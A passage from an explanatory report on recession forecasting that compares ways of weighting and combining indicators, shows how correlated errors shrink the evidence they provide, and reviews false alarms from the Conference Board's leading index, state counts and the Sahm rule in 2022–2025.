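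Weights based on the fit to growth did very poorly. With employment data, they did worse than never forecasting a recession, which would have had a QPS of 0.264. On the full data, this method gave almost all the weight to the Ohio model, because Ohio's employment best explained national employment. But Ohio's model had the worst recession record of the 50, with a QPS of 0.247, while Virginia's had the best, at 0.097. This strongly supports Hymans's objection that a close fit to growth in every month is the wrong target. Berge's Bayesian weights did well partly because he fitted them to the recession dates themselves.

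The fixed weights based on recession records are mild. Each model's weight is proportional to one divided by its score, so Virginia gets about two and a half times Ohio's weight. This forecast did slightly better than equal weights in one column and slightly worse in the other two. The monthly updating is much more aggressive. Every month it multiplies each model's weight by one divided by its score, while gradually discounting the past, so a model whose score stays 10% lower than another's ends up with about eight times the weight. This version beat equal weights for the current month, by 16% with employment and 23% with production.

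State data added little to the national production series, though. The single national model, which used no state data, scored 0.102, almost the same as the best combination in the table. In a second set of models, which treat national and state growth jointly, the best combination scored 0.092 and equal weights scored 0.109.

Guérin and Leiva-Leon also ran simulations with 20 artificial series, in which equal weights did much worse than updated weights. With the least noisy data, equal weights scored 0.443 and updated weights 0.027, where lower is better. Three features of the simulations favoured estimated weights, and none is guaranteed when forecasting real recessions. Some of the series hardly reacted to recessions, so there was a lot to gain from weighting. The simulated recessions all followed the same pattern, and the methods were scored on the same data used to estimate the weights.

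State employment helped more in the probit of Owyang and colleagues, who compared Bayesian averaging with and without the state data. Their five national series were the yield gap, the federal funds rate, share prices, employment and industrial production. For forecasts one month ahead between 1979 and 2013, adding the state data lowered the QPS, which they also multiply by two, from 0.12 to 0.08. Nearly all the gain came in recession months, when the QPS fell from 0.47 to 0.23.

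Owyang and colleagues also tried including every series at once, which would be expected to cause overfitting. In recession months, this model scored 0.23 for the current month, compared with 0.15 for Bayesian averaging (lower is better). One month ahead, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.23 for Bayesian averaging, although it classified slightly fewer months correctly. They describe the full model as a deterioration, but by their figures it was clearly worse only for the current month.

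Ng (2014), in *Viewpoint*, used boosting to screen the largest pool, with as many as 1,500 candidates made up of 132 monthly series and their lags. Fewer than ten were important from 1961 to 2011, so an average of 1,500 single-indicator forecasts would barely differ from the base rate. A forecaster might still have been unable to pick those few in advance, because Ng also found that the importance of the yield gap and of corporate bond spreads varied from one recession to the next.

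Equal weights do fairly well when the models in the pool are about equally useful, as most of the 50 state models are. They do badly when the pool has a few strong indicators and many weak ones, as in Berge's list, which includes the strong yield gap and the weak money supply. Estimated weights can exploit that difference if they are fitted to predict recessions and if the method limits how many weights must be estimated from the data.

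### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Most of the gains from better weights are at short horizons. In Guérin and Leiva-Leon's test, the scores for forecasts six months ahead are nearly the same with equal weights, weights based on recession records or no weights. They are also close to the 0.229 that a constant forecast, which reflects only how common recessions are, would get. The probability of a decline in output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters did no better, with a score of 0.226.

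The benefit of state data in Owyang and colleagues' probit disappears even sooner. Two months ahead, the QPS is 0.15 with state data and 0.14 without it, and three months ahead it is 0.18 and 0.15. This is probably because state employment reflects current activity. It can help detect a recession that has just begun, but there is little reason to expect it to predict one that starts next year.

In the 2007–2009 recession, adding state data gave an earlier signal at the one-month horizon. The forecast probability of recession first passed 50% for March 2008 with the state data, and for August with national data alone. The March forecast would have been available at the end of February. However, the probability with state data fell back to 10% for June before rising again. These figures come from revised data. When Owyang and colleagues repeated the exercise on real-time data from July 2007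 to June 2011, the score over all months was 0.24 with or without the state data. Adding the state data improved the forecasts for recession months and worsened those for expansion months.

The yield gap is the dominant indicator twelve months ahead. On the full data, Bayesian averaging had an AUC of 0.890, no better than the yield gap alone at 0.89. Boosting with curved effects had an AUC of 0.953, and 0.943 out of sample, the strongest result for any method at that horizon. Boosting may do better because the yield gap matters mainly after it crosses some level, which a straight line cannot capture.

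Despite these good AUCs, the methods did not give useful warnings of particular recessions. The 2001 recession ran from April to November. Twelve months ahead, only the curved boosting model gave a clear signal, with probabilities above 65% for September 2001 to January 2002. Its signal came five months late and lasted two months after the recession ended. Before the 2007–2009 recession, the highest probability from any method at this horizon was 45%, from Bayesian averaging. The yield gap had turned negative in late 2006 and early 2007, but by at most 0.4 percentage points, and building permits recovered briefly in early 2007 before collapsing.

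Until 2007, the yield gap and building permits each had an inclusion probability above 70% in the Bayesian average for 12 months ahead. After the recession, the probability for permits fell to zero. If one recession can remove an indicator from the model, the earlier recessions had not established its weight very firmly. Ng reached a similar conclusion about the whole period since 1990, when warning signals were "sporadic and easy to miss". Some employment series helped predict the last two recessions in her data, when the interest-rate spreads were uninformative.

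Actual forecasts have done worse than backtests. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) cites a review by the economist James Hamilton of how several published models performed as the 2007–2009 recession arrived. A yield-curve model's recession probability peaked at 50% in April 2007 and was 0.1% in August 2008. A Markov-switching model of four monthly indicators did not signal a recession until January 2009, a month after the NBER had announced it.

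### How many recessions each test covers

Theobald (2012), in *Combining Recession Probability Forecasts from a Dynamic Probit Indicator*, compared ways of combining recession forecasts for Germany on real-time data from 2007 to 2011. The forecasts came from versions of one probit model that differed in the interest-rate spread they used and in how a statistical procedure selected the lags. One month ahead, a simple average of ten versions had a root mean squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for a Bayesian average that took account of the correlations between the models' errors. The simple average signalled the recession in April 2008 and the Bayesian average in July. The data cover only one recession, and a test with one recession can favour almost any method.

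This agrees with Smith and Wallis's advice to leave out the covariances, since estimated covariances should cause the most trouble when the models are nearly identical. But the comparison covers only one recession, and the Bayesian average used eight forecasts instead of ten. Two months ahead, the Bayesian average had the smaller average absolute error, 0.124 compared with 0.136. A third method, which also averaged forecasts made at different times for the same month, did best overall.

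Financial crises provide many more cases than recessions do. Kaminsky (1999), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, studied 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. She treated an unusually large move in an indicator's dangerous direction as a signal, and built four composite indexes from these signals. The simplest counts them. Another divides each signal by the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its false-alarm rate divided by its hit rate.

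In the earlier example of one strong and four weak indicators, the strong one (hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 10%) would get a weight of 8 and each weak one (60% and 40%) a weight of 1.5. The strong indicator would therefore get 5.3 times the weight of each weak one, close to the 4.4 times given by the more complex log-odds formula.

Kaminsky found that the index using each indicator's track record was the best of the four. That makes sense, since a hit rate estimated from 76 crises is far more precise than one estimated from 12 recessions. However, she compared the indexes mainly on the same data that supplied the track records, and crises in neighbouring countries often come together, so the number of independent cases is smaller than 76. The comparison also assumes that an indicator is equally reliable in Finland and Bolivia. Her results also partly support counting, because almost no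 crisis followed a single bad shock.

Recent studies of recession detection have searched very large numbers of rules, and their results show that a dozen recessions provide little evidence for choosing among them. Each rule smooths and transforms one or more series and signals a recession when the result crosses a threshold. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data (2026)* found 137,457 rules that fit US history from 1947 to 2021 without a missed recession or a false alarm. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data (2026)* used the same approach and found 1,844,564 such rules for 1970 to 2021.

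So many rules have a perfect record on past recessions that such a record is almost no reason to trust any one of them. Both studies narrow the rules by how soon each one detected recessions and how much the delay varied, keeping two for the United States and six for Japan. That choice relies on the same past recessions, so it could also be partly luck.

Michaillat uses only two series, the unemployment rate and the rate of job vacancies, because agencies barely revise them. From these he builds 95,832 indicators, of which 1,028 have a perfect record over the 15 US recessions since 1929. He then compares 34 methods for choosing among those 1,028, some of which pick a single indicator and some a combination. He tests each method by applying it only to data from before a past episode, then scoring its choice on that episode.

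Choosing the single rule with the earliest definite signals did best on average, and choosing rules for their earliest first warnings did worst, even though most users want early warning. A rule that signals very early in past data probably fits the details of those recessions too closely.

The rule that now performs best takes the smaller of two movements, the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies. This is a strict form of counting, because the smaller movement can cross a threshold only if both do. The rule has no fitted weight for each series, but it was chosen from thousands of candidates using past recessions.

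Michaillat also simulated how the whole procedure would have performed since 1978, using only earlier data to choose the rule at each stage. Its first warning came on average 5.2 months before the NBER's announcement, about a month after the recession began. It reached certainty about the recession after 4.8 months, compared with 6.3 months for the NBER. The rule chosen with data up to 2025 would have reached certainty after 2.8 months, so choosing the rule with hindsight shortens the delay by about two months. All of these figures measure how quickly a recession is recognised after it begins, not how well it is forecast.

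The procedure used the same rule from 1995 to 2022, which detected the recessions of 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020 before the NBER announced them. The rule then falsely signalled a recession during the labour-market slowdown of 2023–2024. Once the training data included that episode, the rule no longer had a perfect record and the procedure replaced it.

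## What happens when many indicators are wrong together

Other indicators raised false alarms, as Michaillat's procedure did. Between 2022 and 2025 the Conference Board's leading index, the gap between long and short interest rates, a count of US states and a rule based on unemployment all pointed to a recession that did not come. Forecasters combine indicators because one can be wrong while the others are right, but this works only if the indicators fail for separate reasons.

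### What ten overlapping indicators are worth

Suppose that each of N standardised indicators has an error with a variance of 1, and that every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The error variance of their average is

[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

An average of n independent indicators has an error variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of signals:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

If n indicators have equally variable errors with a positive pairwise correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) indicators with independent errors. Ten indicators with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore worth 10/4.6, or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent indicators can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case.

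| Number of indicators | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 166 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The last row has 166 series, the number Stekler and Zhao counted. With a correlation of 0.4, 166 series would be little more useful than ten.

The correlation in the formula is between the indicators' errors, not the indicators themselves. Good leading indicators should all fall before a recession, but if they fall together for some other reason, their errors are correlated.

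### How overlap affects each method

The table compares ten independent indicators with ten that have a correlation of 0.4 with one another. Each indicator is measured in standard deviations from its average in expansions. It signals a recession when it is more than 0.84 standard deviations below that average, which happens in 20% of expansion months. The last row assumes that all ten readings are exactly one standard deviation below their expansion averages, that this is also their average in recessions, and that 12% of months are recession months.

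| | Independent | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of a count that needs six of the ten | 0.6% | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of an equal-weighted average with a threshold of −0.8 | 0.6% | 12% |
| Correct probability of recession when all ten are low | 95% | 29% |

Correlation among the indicators hurts the count slightly less than it hurts the average. Reducing each reading to a yes or no lowers the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.23, so the ten yes-or-no readings are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, although each carries less information than a full reading.

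Naive Bayes adds up the evidence as though the indicators were independent, so it would report 95% when the right answer is 29%. A logit with all ten indicators estimates the overlap and would come close to 29% if the overlap is the same as in its data. It cannot do better than the average, though, because equal weights are already the best weights when indicators are equally reliable and equally correlated. No other weights raise the effective number of independent indicators above 2.2.

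Capital Spectator's *The US Leading Economic Index Takes One For The Team* (2024), a post on a financial blog, recommends combining many indicators because they are highly unlikely to all fail at once. In the example, all ten would give a false signal together about once in ten million months if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.4, this would happen about once in 270 months. *The Case Against Lone Recession Indicators Is Stronger Than Ever* (2024), a later post on the same blog, compares relying on one indicator to crossing the Pacific with one engine. Extra engines protect against a mechanical fault, but not against a shared problem such as bad fuel.

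### Grouping related series first

A forecaster can reduce the overlap by averaging related series within groups and then averaging the groups. The Conference Board's ten components divide fairly naturally into five groups. Four components describe manufacturing (weekly hours and the three measures of new orders), three are financial (share prices, the yield gap and the credit index), and unemployment claims, building permits and consumer expectations can each stand alone.

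Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.7 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The ten components are then equivalent to 3.4 independent signals if each component has equal weight, and to 3.8 if each of the five groups does. The gain is larger when the list is more lopsided. If eight of ten series belong to one group with a correlation of 0.8, weighting the groups equally raises the effective number of signals from 1.7 to 2.6.

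Grouping needs only a judgement about which series are alike, not an estimate of every correlation. It also works for a count, with one vote per group. But grouping deals only with overlap inside the groups. If the correlation between groups rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the five-group average is worth 2.0 independent signals and the plain average 1.9, so grouping gains almost nothing. Higher interest rates could cause such an increase, since they affect housing, share prices, credit and the yield gap at the same time.

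There was little sign in past data that the groups could fail together. For each series, Levanon and colleagues' work on the 2012 revision identified the 34 quarters between 1959 and 2011 in which it was most probably in a low-growth regime. They chose 34 because that was the number of recession quarters. The table shows how many of these fell in ordinary expansions, more than three quarters from any recession. Levanon and colleagues also scored each series by adding the quarters that fell before or during recessions and subtracting those that fell at the end of recessions or in expansions.

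| Series | Score | False quarters in ordinary expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Yield gap | 17 | 7 |
| Unemployment claims | 12 | 4 |
| Building permits | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer-goods orders | 6 | 4 |
| Share prices | 5 | 9 |
| Consumer expectations (Michigan survey) | 4 | 7 |
| Purchasing managers' new orders | 1 | 5 |
| Capital-goods orders without aircraft | 1 | 6 |
| Weekly hours | 0 | 9 |
| Revised leading index | 19 | 0 |

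Each of the nine series had at least four false quarters, but the index that combines them with the credit index had none, so their errors must have come mostly at different times and cancelled out. Levanon and colleagues chose the components using the same data, which makes the index look better than it is, but the previous version had only three false quarters. Anyone using this record to estimate how often the components were wrong together would have concluded that the index was well protected.

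### The duration, depth and diffusion rule

The Conference Board turns its index into a recession signal with what it calls the 3Ds rule. Duration is how long the index has been falling, depth is how far it has fallen, and diffusion is how widely the fall has spread among the components. As defined in the Conference Board's *LEI signals US on cusp of recession* (2022), the rule signals a recession when two conditions hold at once:

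- Most of the ten components have weakened over six months, so that the diffusion index is below 50.
- The leading index has fallen over the same six months at an annual rate of more than 4.0%.

The second condition measures both duration and depth, so the three Ds are two numbers. The first, the diffusion index, is a count, and the second is an equal-weighted average. Requiring both makes sense because the diffusion index also drops below 50 in slowdowns. The Conference Board acknowledges several periods when most components weakened and no recession followed. But both numbers come from the same ten series, so the second condition is not an independent check on the first.

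The rule has no fitted weights, but it has a fitted threshold, which the Conference Board describes as a median. The threshold has changed as the Board has updated its data, from −4.4% in *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, the release for December 2023, to −4.3% in the release for July 2026. At either annual rate, an index would fall by about 2.2% in six months.

The diffusion condition changed too. The Conference Board (2025) required a reading below 50 in its release for January 2025, and one "at or below 50" a month later. If each of the ten components is as likely to rise as to fall, and they move independently, the reading would be below 50 (four or fewer rising) 38% of the time and at or below 50 (five or fewer rising) 62% of the time. The new wording may only describe what the Board was already doing, but a reader who applied the published rule would have got different answers.

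### The rule's record since 2022

The leading index reached a record high in December 2021 and fell every month from March 2022. Dan Burns (2024) reported for Reuters that the Conference Board first announced a recession signal in July 2022. The following month the Board said the economy was on the cusp of a recession, and it later forecast an "imminent recession around the beginning of 2023". The warning appeared in 19 monthly reports in a row, until February 2024. Output, hiring and consumer spending grew faster than their trends throughout.

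In January 2024 the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index fell for the 23rd month in a row, but six of its ten components had improved over the previous six months, so the diffusion condition for a recession signal was no longer met. The Conference Board gave this as its reason for dropping the signal, though it still expected growth near zero in the second and third quarters. This was a rare case in which the difference between breadth and size mattered in practice, because a minority of components pulled the average down and the diffusion count doesn't measure the size of their declines.

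The signal came on again for September 2024, when the Conference Board (2024) added that the economy "may only slow ahead", and was off by the Board's release for December. It returned in April, May and June 2025. In *Conference Board Leading Economic Index June 2025* (2025), the Board blamed low consumer expectations, weak manufacturing orders and rising unemployment claims, but it did not forecast a recession and expected growth of 1.6% for the year.

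The index fell by 2.6% from January to July 2025, an annual rate of about 5.1%, well past the threshold. Georgia CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Falls Slightly* (2026), a reprint of the release for January 2026, reports that it fell by half as much over the next six months. That is an annual rate of about 2.6%, too slow for a signal. The Conference Board reported at the end of 2025 that the rule had not signalled since August.

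The Conference Board therefore followed its rule in 2022 and 2023 and overrode it in 2024 and 2025. It was right to override the rule, but a forecast that depends on deciding when to believe the rule is partly a judgement, as Morris's defence of the 1951 signal was. A test of the rule alone has to count all of these episodes against it.

In 2026 the index recovered. The Conference Board (2026) called a recession unlikely in its release for April, although the six-month trend was still negative. The Board reported that by July the index was 0.2% higher than six months earlier, its first such gain in over four years. The Board then forecast economic growth of 1.9% for 2026 and named business investment in AI as the main support and weak consumer spending as the main risk. In September it reported that the index had fallen 0.1% in August. Mark (2026), in *The economic data is improving, even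 with investors still bracing for trouble*, reports that the latest reading in November was a gain of 0.1%.

The 2022 signal is unlikely to have just been early. In Levanon and colleagues' study, the version of the index they were replacing had peaked between 5 and 18 months before each of the eight recessions from 1960 to 2007. By November 2026, 59 months had passed since the December 2021 peak.

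### Counts of states

A diffusion index can count regions instead of indicators, but having more components to count did not prevent a false signal in 2022. In December of that year, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used the Philadelphia Fed's monthly index of economic activity for each state to estimate how many states must be in decline before a national recession is likely. They found that the threshold was 26. In October 2022, the latest month they had, 27 states were in decline, but no recession followed.

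The fifty states share one interest rate, one currency and many of the same customers, so their errors are far from independent. If the correlation between those errors were 0.4, the fifty states would provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. A threshold of 26 is also an estimate from a handful of recessions, as Stekler and Zhao's was, and a count of 27 is only one state above it.

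In August 2025 Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, judged that 21 states and the District of Columbia were in recession or at high risk of one, 13 states were holding steady and 16 were growing. The first group made up 42% of the states but produced a little under a third of US output. California and New York, which together produce more than a fifth, were among the 13 holding steady.

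The struggling states made up 42% of all states but only a third of output, because many of them were small. Share of output is the better measure of whether the national economy is shrinking, since a recession in Wyoming barely affects the total. The number of states better shows how far a decline has spread. Zandi's estimate was below half on both measures, though by his estimate the outcome depended heavily on two large states. His categories included states that were only at risk, so his 21 and the St. Louis Fed's 26 measure different things.

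### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed her rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals that a recession has started when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The rule detects recessions but does not forecast them. When Sahm proposed it, it had been right about every US recession since 1970.

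In July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.3%, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May. The three-month average was 4.13%, up from a low of 3.60% a year earlier, and the increase of 0.53 percentage points triggered the Sahm rule. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun. She pointed out that unemployment can rise because employers lay people off or because more people start looking for work, and that high immigration had recently added many new job seekers. The rule does not distinguish between these causes.

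It was a false alarm. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in October* (2026) reports that the reading was back at zero by October 2026. The gap between Treasury yields was also positive again by then.

The Sahm rule uses a single series, so it has no weights to get wrong. It still illustrates the overlap problem, because people often cited it in 2024 as confirmation of other warnings. Michaillat's rule relies on the same unemployment rate, and the state indexes behind the St. Louis Fed's count include state unemployment rates. A forecaster who saw all three point to a recession had much less evidence than three independent signals would provide.

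### Whether other weights would have avoided the alarms

Weights based on past performance would probably have made the alarm of 2022 worse. Weighting the nine series in the earlier table in proportion to their scores would have given the yield gap 31% of the weight and building permits 16%, or 47% together, compared with 22% under equal weights. Both react directly to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised from near zero to more than 5% in 2022 and 2023. The yield gap was one of the signals that failed, and housing construction was already weakening by the summer of 2022.

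Unemployment claims, with 22% of the weight, would have counted against a recession, because they never rose as they do in one. A forecaster who relied mainly on claims would have avoided the alarm. But she would have needed a reason to rely on them beforehand, and Berge's results strongly favoured the yield gap over claims at a one-year horizon.

Levanon and colleagues mention a more formal attempt by van Dijk, who in 2011 used a Bayesian method to estimate unequal weights for the index's components. Supplier deliveries and the real money supply, the two components that the Conference Board dropped in 2012, received almost no weight. Removing them had therefore already given the index the useful part of van Dijk's weighting by the time it failed.

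Grouping would not have prevented the first alarm either. In August 2022 the Conference Board listed consumer pessimism, share prices, housing and manufacturing among the weak points, and these cover nearly all the groups. Grouping might have helped more in 2025, when rising share prices were offsetting weakness concentrated in consumer expectations and orders, but this is a guess because the effect depends on how far each component fell.

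A stricter threshold could have removed some of the false signals, but it would also have shortened the warnings before real recessions. Such a threshold is easy to find in hindsight. The 1996 revision that McGuckin and Ozyildirim reviewed also removed past false signals, but the index later produced new ones.

### Explanations and official dates

Ed Yardeni, a market economist quoted by Capital Spectator, blamed the index's composition and wanted more weight on services. The criticism has some merit, because four of the ten components describe manufacturing, one describes housebuilding, and none measures services directly. After the pandemic, consumers shifted spending from goods back to services, so factory orders could be weak while the wider economy grew.

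Yardeni also accused the Conference Board of changing its rule of thumb in February 2024, from three consecutive monthly declines to the number of components falling over six months, to avoid admitting that the index had been misleading. The charge doesn't hold up, because the Conference Board had published both conditions of the 3Ds rule in August 2022, before the rule failed.

Axios, which Capital Spectator also quotes, listed temporary-help employment, the yield curve and the leading index among the signals that had failed. It blamed the "quirks of the pandemic business cycle", a series of disruptions to supply and demand. If Axios is right, the failures had a common cause that forecasters could not have estimated, because it was absent from the data behind every weight and threshold. The explanation is convenient, though, since almost any failure can be blamed on unusual circumstances.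 Zarnowitz held that every recession has its own causes, and the same applies to expansions.

The Conference Board has not followed Yardeni's advice. Its list of components in July 2026 was still the same as after the 2012 revision. It did revise the index's history. The level for January 2026 was first published as 97.5, but the July figures imply a January level of about 99.3. Most of the difference probably comes from a benchmark revision, and the Conference Board's release for May 2026 compares the indexes before and after it. The revision made the earlier history look less bleak but left the decline from July 2025 to January 2026 at 1.3%.

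The NBER has dated no recession since the one that ended in April 2020. Its longest delay in announcing a peak was 12 months, so it would very probably have announced by now any recession that began between 2022 and late 2025. Recent data do not suggest a current recession either. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) puts real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, although employment has lagged behind output and real consumption was flat over the last two months of data.
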